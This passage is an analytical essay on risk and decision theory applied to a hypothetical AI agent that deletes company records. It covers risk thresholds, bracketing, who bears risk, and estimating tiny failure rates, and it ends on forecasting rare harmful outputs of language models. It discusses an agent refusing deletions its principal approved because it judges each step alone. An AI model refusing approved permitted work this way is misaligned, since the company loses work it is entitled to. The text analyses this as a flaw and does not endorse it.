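The same rule causes trouble when risks accumulate. Smith describes a damaged building with 20 roof supports, all of which must hold. Each has passed careful tests, so its failure would be improbable and abnormal. It may still be likely that at least one will fail, but that would be no less abnormal than the failure of a single support. The theory could therefore allow someone to move in without considering that the roof might collapse, a problem Smith leaves open.

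For the record-deleting agent, the result depends on whether a failure would need a special explanation, such as a corrupted index. If any wrong deletion would need one, then "at least one wrong deletion in 300,000" needs no more explanation than a single wrong deletion, and the agent may ignore a 95% chance of failure. If a failure somewhere in the series would need no special explanation, the rule implies that at least one deletion could fail without one. When all the deletions are alike, this is true of each of them, so the agent must consider the risk even when deleting a single record. The number of deletions makes no difference in either case, so the company cannot use normic risk to determine when a series has become too long.

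Lundgren and Stefánsson have also criticised the theory, and Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers three objections, including the playground-paint problem, which arises for abnormal risks as well as improbable ones. Smith is willing either to accept that the paints are equivalent or to let ordinary expected utility break ties. Tie-breaking would make the agent choose the delete command that keeps a copy, but only if the commands were otherwise exactly equal. If the safer command cost a cent more, the theory would permit the agent to choose the riskier one to save the cent.

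Another objection is that the theory lets people ignore abnormal conditions that doctors can treat cheaply, such as early Lyme disease without symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the disease when booking a trip, but a bite would make the disease easier to explain, so the traveller might have to consider it. This answer is sensible for someone planning a trip but less helpful to a health service deciding whether to screen a million people, some of whom will certainly be ill.

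The third objection is that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. Very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are rarer in buildings than low levels and far more dangerous. Smith answers that a high level would be abnormal if the building materials had passed a thorough test, but not if we knew only the average level. He accepts that the theory will sometimes ignore extreme outcomes, and thinks it should. Otherwise, someone choosing between two grocery shops might have to worry about which route was more likely to lead to a collision with a diplomat and then a nuclear war.

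### When two permitted risks exceed the limit

Ethical theories that forbid an act whatever its benefits face a similar problem. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how sure must someone be that a target is not innocent? One answer is to permit the killing when the chance of innocence is below some limit. Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that this answer leads to contradictions.

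In their example, two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but not an innocent one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory then permits him to shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 7.8%.

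In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that the limit can be kept if the prohibition is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, each skier can object only to his own 4% risk of wrongful death. Nobody bears the combined 7.8% risk, so the marksman may shoot both.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) finds that an individual limit of this kind can favour much worse acts. With a limit of 10%, a soldier would be forbidden to shoot one person who had a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But he would be allowed to let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant would have only a 10% chance of dying. The reply also fails when the same person bears every risk.

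This matters for the record-deleting agent because its principal, the company, bears every loss. The company can object to the 97% chance of a failure in a year, even though each deletion adds a risk of only 1 in 100,000. The individual reply would fit better if each record belonged to a different customer and a failure harmed only that customer. No customer would then face a large risk, though at least one would almost certainly suffer a loss.

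For absolute prohibitions, Huemer rejects the alternative of applying the limit to the whole series, using criminal trials as an example. Suppose the limit is again 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times lower, or 1 in 20,000. A million convictions could still include about 50 innocent people, so a limit on the series would forbid almost any justice system for a large society. If each juror had a personal limit instead, jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof because some had already served on other juries.

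Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice separately, but admits the strange result that if the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, he may do so only if he could also shoot them separately. Tarsney also finds it implausible that one person may take a risk which another may not, merely because the other has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". That doubt is reasonable for personal morality, but it has less force against a company's risk budget, because the company sets the limit to protect itself and, if the work is valuable enough, can raise the limit or pay to reduce the risk.

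Huemer's own solution is to drop absolute prohibitions and weight each possible wrong by its probability times its seriousness. This has the same form as the expected-loss rule. It avoids the contradiction because it has no cutoff that two acts could each fall below but together exceed.

### The cost of ignoring nothing

But if an agent counts every possibility, a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can decide everything it does. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows how hard this is to avoid.

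In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so every trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a guaranteed year for a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die without gaining any time.

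Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain benefit.
- **Timidity:** at some point, even an unlimited increase in the prize cannot make up for a very small reduction in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

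The trilemma also applies to losses. Under a reckless theory of losses, 1,000 years of certain misery is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough period of misery. A reckless agent is also easy to manipulate, since anyone can stop it from working by describing a terrible enough disaster, as the stranger did with the wallet. And if infinite outcomes are possible, a reckless agent ranks any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above every finite prize.

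Timid theories avoid this if they limit how good or bad an outcome can be. An ordinary company's losses have such a limit. If a firm is worth $4 million and is risk-neutral, a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying it has an expected loss of $0.000004. This is too small to outweigh a $20 benefit, so the agent can include it in its calculation and doesn't need a threshold. The exception, as before, is a firm with logarithmic utility, which would refuse even the smallest chance of losing everything.

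But an agent that counted no losses beyond the $4 million the firm itself could lose would treat bankrupting the firm and all its customers as no worse than bankrupting the firm alone. Once the agent can cause large harms to outsiders, the difficulty that Beckstead and Thomas describe applies again.

None of this makes 1 in 100,000 a remote possibility. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, points out that people routinely try to prevent, reduce or insure against one-in-a-million risks. "Pascalian" refers to cases like the stranger's threat, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, allowed that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but said it is not irrational for a nuclear engineer to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Repetition can raise the stakes in a similar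 way, because someone who takes the first risk a million times will cause one death on average.

### A threshold for the whole series

The company can avoid the worst results of a threshold by applying it to the total risk of everything the agent ignores. *Dealing with Uncertainty about Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, argues for limiting risks in aggregate. Hundreds of chemicals in drinking water would give people reason to worry even if each posed a cancer risk of no more than 1 in 10 million a year. Regulators have considered stricter cutoffs for food additives than for radiation because there are more additives.

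For example, a firm with a 1% yearly ceiling on the chance of failure might set aside a tenth of it, or 0.1%, for risks that the agent does not examine. If the firm plans 365,000 deletions that year, the ignored risks of each deletion may total no more than 1 in 365 million. The agent's usual p is 3,650 times that limit, so the agent may not ignore it. Splitting a failure into lost invoices and lost contracts no longer lets the agent ignore more risk, because both count towards the same total. The firm still has to estimate a rough upper bound on the risks it hasn't studied, which is part of the work that Lundgren and Stefánsson say a threshold cannot remove.

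A threshold can also be a rule for saving attention. Suppose an engineer would need an afternoon, costing $500, to examine one kind of failure and find a way to prevent it. For the usual failure, with a $1 million loss and a probability of one in 100,000 per deletion, this one-time work could pay for itself after 50 deletions. If the probability were one in a billion, it would take 500,000 deletions.

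The company could reasonably ignore the one-in-a-billion failure if it planned 10,000 deletions, but not if it planned a million. It should therefore record how many deletions it assumed when it chose to ignore the failure, and reconsider if the agent's workload exceeds that number or if the company adds agents.

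## Should an agent judge each action alone or the whole series?

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague turned it down but said he would accept 100 such bets. A single bet gains $50 on average and loses money half the time. A hundred independent bets gain $5,000 on average and lose money only if at least 67 tosses are lost, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

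An agent with the colleague's attitude might refuse to delete one record but agree to delete 100,000. Its principal would have to decide whether to ask it about a single deletion or about the whole series.

### Why the colleague's answers conflict

Samuelson proved that the colleague's answers are inconsistent under expected utility theory if he would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the series could leave him with. Suppose he has taken 99 bets and may take one more. However the 99 turned out, he would refuse the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so he can't prefer 100 bets to none.

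The condition about wealth is strong. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse the bet only if they had less than $200. Suppose instead that a person's attitude to bets does not depend on their wealth, and that they are just cautious enough to refuse this one. Under expected utility theory, they would also refuse a coin toss that risked $145, no matter how large the prize. Few people are that cautious, which suggests that something other than the shape of their utility function makes them refuse small bets.

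In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) think refusing the bet is usually an error. The colleague treated the bet as an isolated event when it was one of thousands of risky choices he would face in his life. They advise managers to do whatever is best on average, except where a loss would be life-changing.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits both of the colleague's answers. Risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best have utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₘ, the value of a gamble is:

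u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₘ)(uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's r lowers the probabilities. Buchak's usual example is r(x) = x², which turns a probability of 1/2 into 1/4.

Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* works through a bet with the same proportions as Samuelson's. In dollars, and with utility equal to money, one bet is worth −$100 + ¼ × $300 = −$25, so the colleague refuses it. Two bets are worth −$12.50. Three are worth about $9, so he accepts them. Stefánsson's earlier paper, *Is risk aversion irrational?* (2018), examines the best argument he could find that moderate caution of this kind is irrational. He concludes that the argument depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks such caution is rational should already doubt.

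The record-deleting agent needs a much longer series before its answer changes. With r(x) = x², a rare loss counts for about twice its probability, so a single deletion must save $20 to be worthwhile instead of $10. If the failures are independent, the requirement falls as the series grows:

| Deletions judged together | Smallest benefit per deletion that justifies the series |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 |
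| 10,000 | $19.09 |
| 100,000 | $15.24 |
| 1,000,000 | $11.77 |

If each deletion saved $18, a company with this attitude would refuse a single deletion but accept any series of more than about 25,000. A series of that length has a 22% chance of at least one failure.

### Narrow and broad bracketing

Economists call judging each choice by itself narrow bracketing, and judging the combined outcome of several choices broad bracketing. Narrow bracketing can leave people worse off even when they are happy with each of their choices. Rabin and Bazerman adapt an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants made two choices on the same sheet of paper. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble.

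Together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give the same chances of gaining $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way, but only 3% of participants made them. When other researchers offered the two combinations directly, for smaller stakes, nobody picked the worse one.

*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) models a person who sorts sources of income into brackets, considers the risks within each bracket jointly, and then adds up the results. It shows that coarser brackets make it easier to avoid choices that are worse whatever happens. A company can make the same mistake if its record-deleting agent is very cautious and its payments agent is not, because it could gain more for the same total risk by shifting some risk from payments to deletions. Using a common price on risk,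 like λ in the earlier risk budget, prevents this without requiring anyone to consider every decision together.

### Rare disasters average out slowly

It is tempting to carry Samuelson's arithmetic straight over to any favourable gamble. For a rare and very large loss, though, a longer series is at first more likely to lose money. These are the figures for deletions that save $20 each:

| Deletions | Average net gain | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of losing money overall |
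|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 40,000 | $400,000 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 100,000 | $1 million | 63.2% | 8.0% |
| 300,000 | $3 million | 95.0% | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | $10 million | over 99.99% | 0.2% |

Until the company has made 50,000 deletions, its savings are too small to cover one failure, so its chance of losing money rises with each deletion, reaching 39%. The chance then falls unevenly as the savings become large enough to cover two failures, then three.

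The spread of results shows the same thing. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, grows with the square root of the number of gambles, while the average total gain grows in direct proportion to that number. The two are equal after nine tosses in Samuelson's bet, but only after 100,000 deletions.

Bundling therefore makes a favourable gamble safer relative to its average gain, but it also makes at least one disaster more likely. A company that can pay for failures out of its savings should look at the last column of the table. If one failure would bankrupt it, it should look instead at the chance of at least one failure, which rises with each repetition.

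### Whose choice is the agent making?

With an AI agent, unlike with Samuelson's colleague, the person who faces one choice and the person who settles the whole series may be different people. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that bears no moral responsibility of its own decides on behalf of some human, and it is often unclear which one. It could stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls the choices of many machines.

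Thoma's first case is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Every life counts equally and nothing else differs. A risk-neutral centre chooses Accident 2, where it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1 even after reflection, and she finds that neither irrational nor immoral. Risk neutrality would still require going to Accident 2 if the chance of success there were only 34%, because the team would save 1.02 people on average.

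Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such cases at once. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average. Compared with Accident 1, each trip to Accident 2 either loses one life or gains two. This is Samuelson's bet with lives in place of hundreds of dollars, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 people is again about 0.04%. Always choosing Accident 1 therefore seems unreasonably cautious.

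Her second case is a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. A pedestrian is stumbling at the roadside, and a car with two passengers is coming up behind in the right lane. Staying in the left lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both passengers. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003, but many drivers would stay put to rule out killing two people.

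Over 100,000 such cases, cars that always stay in lane kill 300 people on average, with about a 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 deaths. (Thoma puts this chance at under 0.1%.) Cars that always change lanes kill 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. Always changing lanes also makes it practically certain that some crashes will kill two people, about 100 crashes in all, whereas staying in lane rules such crashes out. Thoma thinks whoever sets the policy should still choose changing lanes because fewer people die in total.

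She concludes that an agent acting for one user should sometimes be risk-averse, or let the user set its attitude to risk, while an agent whose design settles many cases should be risk-neutral in each. Designers usually build an agent to achieve as much of its objective as possible on average, so they have adopted the high-level answer, risk neutrality, often without noticing they had a choice.

The number of cases a designer needs depends heavily on how favourable the gamble is. If the chance of a successful rescue at Accident 2 were 34%, a policy of always going there would have a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy over 100 cases. Bringing that chance below 1% would take roughly 27,000 cases. Thoma's argument holds for "sufficiently many" decisions, which can be more than a designer will ever control when the gamble is only slightly favourable.

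Thoma thinks both perspectives have drawbacks. Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, and a company or government that imposes risk neutrality takes over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. Users may also feel responsible for what their machines do, and would have to live with choices they would never have made. But a designer who defers to cautious users knowingly accepts more deaths in total. Thoma also doubts that designers and users can simply share responsibility, because each could be blamed for a choice that made sense only from the other's point of view.

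Whether the record-deleting agent should proceed depends largely on who pays for a failure. Suppose a vendor supplies it to 1,000 small firms, each worth $1.1 million and with 100 records to delete. If the vendor covers the losses, the agent should go ahead, because the 100,000 deletions bring $2 million in benefits against $1 million in expected losses. If each firm bears its own loss, a firm with logarithmic utility should still refuse, as before, because the $20 benefit per deletion is too small to justify the risk. There is a 63% chance that at least one firm suffers a failure, and the other firms' savings would not compensate it.

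Thoma sets aside how risks are distributed among people, but here the answer depends on it. The vendor can justifiably take the high-level view if it pools the losses. It could do this by charging $12 per deletion and covering every failure. Each firm would gain $8 per deletion without risk, and the vendor would earn $2 on average, though it would need a reserve for the 26% chance of two or more failures. Without such an arrangement, the vendor is averaging over losses that it does not bear, so the agent should follow the firm's attitude to risk.

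### When bundling gives the wrong answer

Thoma's two calculations depend on three premises, and some repeated catastrophic risks violate all of them.

The outcomes must be sufficiently independent. If the rescue centre's 100 cases all depended on the same untested piece of equipment, always choosing Accident 2 would have a 50% chance of saving nobody. Stefánsson makes the same point with three bets that win or lose together. With r(x) = x², they are worth −$75, three times as bad as one bet, although three independent bets were worth taking. Some correlation does no harm, and how much a cautious person can tolerate depends on the bets and the person. If a record-deleting agent has a hidden fault in its date-matching code, the outcomes of its deletions may be almost perfectly correlated.

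Value must also add up across cases, so that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. This is plausible for lives saved in separate accidents, but it fails for a firm that one loss would bankrupt, because the savings from later deletions come too late to help. It also fails for any disaster that ends the series. Stefánsson excludes such gambles from his argument for bundling, and notes that a planner who takes a longer view should be more averse to them, since they put more good opportunities at stake.

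Finally, one policy must govern every case. If 1,000 operators each write their own instructions for the agent, or change them halfway through, nobody is choosing the aggregate outcome that Thoma describes. But a single policy also repeats any mistake in the estimates behind it. Suppose the rescue centre believes the chance at Accident 2 is 50% when it is really 30%. A human coordinator with that belief would make one poor decision, while the centre would make 100. It would save 90 people on average instead of 100, and have a 78% chance of doing worse than the safe policy. With more cases, that chance would approach certainty.

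Applying one policy to every action can therefore undermine the assumption that the risks are independent. The outcomes may be independent of each other, but every decision relies on the same estimate of the odds, so an error in that estimate affects all of them. Before relying on repetition to average out the risk, a designer needs to know that the gamble is favourable, which is very hard to establish when the probability of failure is 1 in 100,000.

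### A game between successive selves

Even when all the premises hold, an agent offered the gambles one at a time may be unable to take the series it prefers. Stefánsson argues that a person can choose only what to do now. They can intend to accept tomorrow's gamble, but they can still refuse it when it comes. A series of 100 bets is therefore like a game with 100 players, each of them the same person at a different moment.

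The last player faces a single bet because the earlier bets are over, and so refuses, as Samuelson's colleague did. The 99th player can predict this refusal, so they also face what amounts to a single bet and refuse. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier player, back to the first. Each of these selves does what it prefers at the time, but together they turn down a series they would all have liked to accept. Stefánsson compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly ruin the pasture they share.

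Each deletion saves the cautious company $18, but the last deletion, considered alone, would have to save $20 to be worth approving. The agent therefore refuses it, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. The company ends up with no deletions, although it would have approved a series of 100,000 and gained $800,000 on average.

The argument works only if the agent at some point believes that the current deletion is the last one, because the unravelling starts there. It also assumes that the agent learns the result of each gamble before the next, which is often untrue of deletions, since a company may not miss a record for months. If the results of 99,999 earlier deletions are still unknown, one more adds only a little to a large existing risk. Under the same risk weighting, that deletion has to save only about $13 to be worthwhile, so the agent goes ahead for $18.

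That calculation illustrates a second argument Stefánsson gives for taking the long view. This argument requires no commitment about future choices. It relies on the fact that a gamble looks worse against a certain background than against an uncertain one. He considers a society whose future wellbeing could be anywhere from −5 to 205 units, and adds a bet that loses one unit or gains two. The bet is worth −0.25 by itself, but adding it to that uncertain future raises the total from 62.02 to 62.27, so the same cautious planner should accept it. A large company whose profits swing by tens of millions of dollars a year can reason this way about a $1 million loss, but a ten-person firm cannot, because the loss would be larger than all its other risks.

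### Can a designer settle the matter in advance?

Some philosophers reply that a rational person can be a resolute chooser, who adopts a plan and sticks to it even when a step goes against their preference at the time. Stefánsson doubts that this is rational, but he does not object to removing the tempting option beforehand. Legislatures do this when they pass laws barring themselves from interfering with the central bank's interest rate.

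Software designers can easily commit to a whole series of actions at once. A company that writes a script to delete 100,000 records makes one choice about all the deletions, and nothing in the script revisits that choice between them. Backward induction therefore doesn't apply, and the company can judge the series as a whole according to its own attitude to risk.

A language-model agent falls between the script and the gambler. Its developer fixes its dispositions in training and the company writes its instructions, but the model still decides again at every step and may decline a deletion that the company approved as part of a batch. The company can avoid this by having the agent list all the records to delete, approving the list once, and running the deletions with ordinary code. A risk-neutral agent doesn't need this procedure, because it values each deletion the same alone or in a series.

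A risk budget also requires commitment, in this case to stopping. Under the earlier 1% budget, an agent that considers only future outcomes would see no reason to stop after 1,000 deletions. It must therefore either treat the principal's limit as binding or run inside a system that enforces it.

Committing to a series becomes dangerous if it stops the agent from learning. Suppose the first 10,000 deletions cause three failures. If the failure probability p were really 1 in 100,000, at least three failures would occur in only about one in 6,500 such runs, so the estimate is almost certainly wrong and the agent should stop. This differs from the gambler's change of heart because the company has learned something new since it approved the series. A sensible policy therefore states in advance what evidence will suspend it, such as a second failure within a month.

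### What developers publish about choosing as a policy

AI developers face the designer's version of this choice on a large scale, because one model answers millions of people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It encourages Claude to treat its answer to a request as a policy for the many people who might send a similar one. It also warns that copies of the same model make correlated choices.

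The idea of a response policy is close to Thoma's high-level perspective, and the warning about copies concerns the weakest premise in her calculations. Both apply more directly to requests from many users than to one agent repeating an action for one company. Extending them to the record-deleting agent would mean asking what would happen if every copy in its position made the same deletion.

The constitution generally favours judgement over strict rules because rules handle unforeseen situations badly. Askell and colleagues explain that rules make most sense where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, or where individual judgement may not be robust enough. Actions that share a risk budget often meet these conditions, because separate judgements can together exceed it. The constitution also says that excessive caution has real downsides, so refusing every deletion would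 not be a safe default.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be a deletion that is clearly acceptable once but doubtful when repeated 100,000 times.

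## How can a very small failure probability be estimated?

The record-deleting agent's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has so far been an assumption. A company that wanted a real estimate could run the agent on test copies of its database and count the wrong deletions. But if the true rate is near 1 in 100,000, most tests of a practical size will find none, and the company will have to decide how much that result proves.

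### The rule of three

The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n independent deletions would have only a 5% chance of all going safely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. By this rule, a hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a risk of up to 3%.

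To show that p is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 deletions without a failure, which take the agent 300 days at its usual pace. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 deletions. The agent must also be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent whose p is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 deletions without a failure, compared with 74% for an agent whose p is 1 in a million.

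The bound is a pessimistic value of p, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several such bounds exaggerates the pessimism. Suppose a job consists of ten kinds of action, each with 30,000 clean runs. The separate bounds are 1 in 10,000 each and add up to 1 in 1,000 for the whole job. But if the job's true risk were that high, 30,000 clean runs of all ten kinds would be almost impossible. The 95% bound for the whole job is actually 1 in 10,000.

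### Bayesian estimates from clean runs

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference gives the probability that the next batch of deletions will go wrong. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what the company believed about p before the test.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1). The chance of m more clean runs after n clean ones is therefore:

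(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With a uniform prior on the failure probability p, the chance that 10,000 clean deletions will be followed by another 10,000 is 10,001/20,001, so the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when little is known, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. With this prior, the chance of m more clean runs after n clean runs is roughly the square root of n/(n + m). That is 71% here, so the chance of at least one failure is 29%.

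The prior matters this much because 10,000 clean runs can't distinguish between the values of p that the company cares about. A clean record would be 99% likely if p were 1 in a million, 90% likely at 1 in 100,000 and still 37% likely at 1 in 10,000. The test practically rules out 1 in 1,000, but the estimate below that level depends mostly on the prior. The uniform prior is also far from neutral about very small values of p. It assigns only a 0.001% chance to p being below 1 in 100,000, compared with 0.2% under the Jeffreys prior.

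These differences change how many clean deletions the agent needs before another one is worth the risk. Under the uniform prior, the next deletion after 10,000 clean ones has a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 and an expected loss of $100. The expected loss falls to $20, the benefit of a deletion, after about 50,000 clean deletions. Under the Jeffreys prior, this takes about 25,000. A company that used the rule-of-three bound as its estimate would wait for 150,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds and uninformative priors can backfire in this way when used to make decisions. It recommends putting all the available information into the prior and using the full range of uncertainty that results.

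Using the full range of possible values for p also changes the cumulative probability. If p were known to be 1 in 10,000, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 deletions would be 63%. Under the uniform prior, the average p is the same but the chance is only 50%. The expected number of failures is still one, because if p is high the agent will probably fail several times.

### What breaks the calculation

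A clean record is evidence about one version of an agent in one environment. Suppose the company has spent 300 days establishing that p is at most 1 in 100,000 and then updates the model. If there is a 5% chance that the new version fails once in 1,000 deletions, that possibility alone adds 1 in 20,000 to the average p, which is five times the earlier limit.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict because a small change rarely ruins a system. They calculate how much the old record can count as evidence when an assessor has, say, 95% confidence that the new version or environment is no worse than the old. A failure-free record for the old version can greatly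 reduce the testing that the new one needs, but in the worst case an extremely long record starts to increase it again. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out that the new version is bad precisely when the old one was excellent, and each further failure-free run of the old version gives that possibility more weight.

Test cases may also be less varied than they look. If the company generates 300,000 test deletions from 300 templates, and the template determines whether the agent fails, it has effectively run only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%, a thousand times higher. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

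The tester must also recognise failures when they occur. If the checking program misses half of the wrong deletions, 300,000 runs with no detected failures only show that p is below 1 in 50,000.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini made the classic argument about these limits in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The requirement was this strict because risk accumulates across a fleet. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying over a 30-year lifetime would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if software runs for t hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. For even odds of a billion hours without failure,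 the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Large faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. The total testing time needed to reach these averages was 22 times the first and 70 times the second.

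Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether other evidence could fill the gap. Even if all ten systems built with a development method have succeeded, an observer who started out ignorant should give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Some software, such as that in the Bell telephone switches, has been very reliable, but the evidence for its reliability came from extensive use.

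Littlewood and Strigini judged their basic message still valid in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing could show. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but with longer tests, more of the doubt concerned whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. A company testing a deletion agent faces the same problem. It could run 300,000 deletions on copies of a database in far less than 300 days, but the tests would have to include the stale files, misplaced credentials and ambiguous instructions that the agent will meet in live work.

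Conservative Bayesian inference was a later response to the problem of choosing a prior. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies it to the case where an assessor has some confidence that a system contains no dangerous fault. The table shows the same method applied to the deletion agent.

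| Belief before the test | Chance of a failure in the next 10,000 deletions, after 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 29% |
| 50% confidence that there is no fault | at most 17% |
| 90% confidence that there is no fault | at most 2.6% |

With 90% confidence that a system is faultless, an assessor can be about 94% sure that it will complete five times as much operation as it has so far without failing. The method therefore suits a gradual release, in which each period without failure justifies more operation in the next. If the operator adds vehicles or agents at a constant rate, the fleet completes that operation sooner, so one year without failure supports roughly another year and a half, rather than the five years it would support if the fleet stayed the same size.

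But these results depend on the initial confidence, and Bishop and colleagues note that engineers have sometimes badly misjudged it. Early Space Shuttle software, for example, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. They also don't expect much confidence that self-driving cars on public roads are faultless, because the cars rely on machine learning. The same doubt applies to language-model agents. A weaker belief about the cars' safety can still reduce the testing needed. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than that target, 69 million miles are enough.

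The least favourable prior can also require much more testing than a convenient one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many clean runs would justify 99% confidence in the next 46. The uniform prior requires 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to very small, small and larger values of p, and looked for the worst distribution consistent with them. This raised the requirement to between 39,000 and 47,000 runs. An assessor who chose the uniform prior for convenience would be relying on details that no evidence supported.

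### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Language models allow another approach, because a tester can measure how close a model comes to failing even when it doesn't fail. For a given prompt, the tester can estimate the probability of a harmful answer by sampling repeatedly or by using the probabilities the model assigns to words.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and studies how its highest values grow with the number of prompts. The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. It then extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

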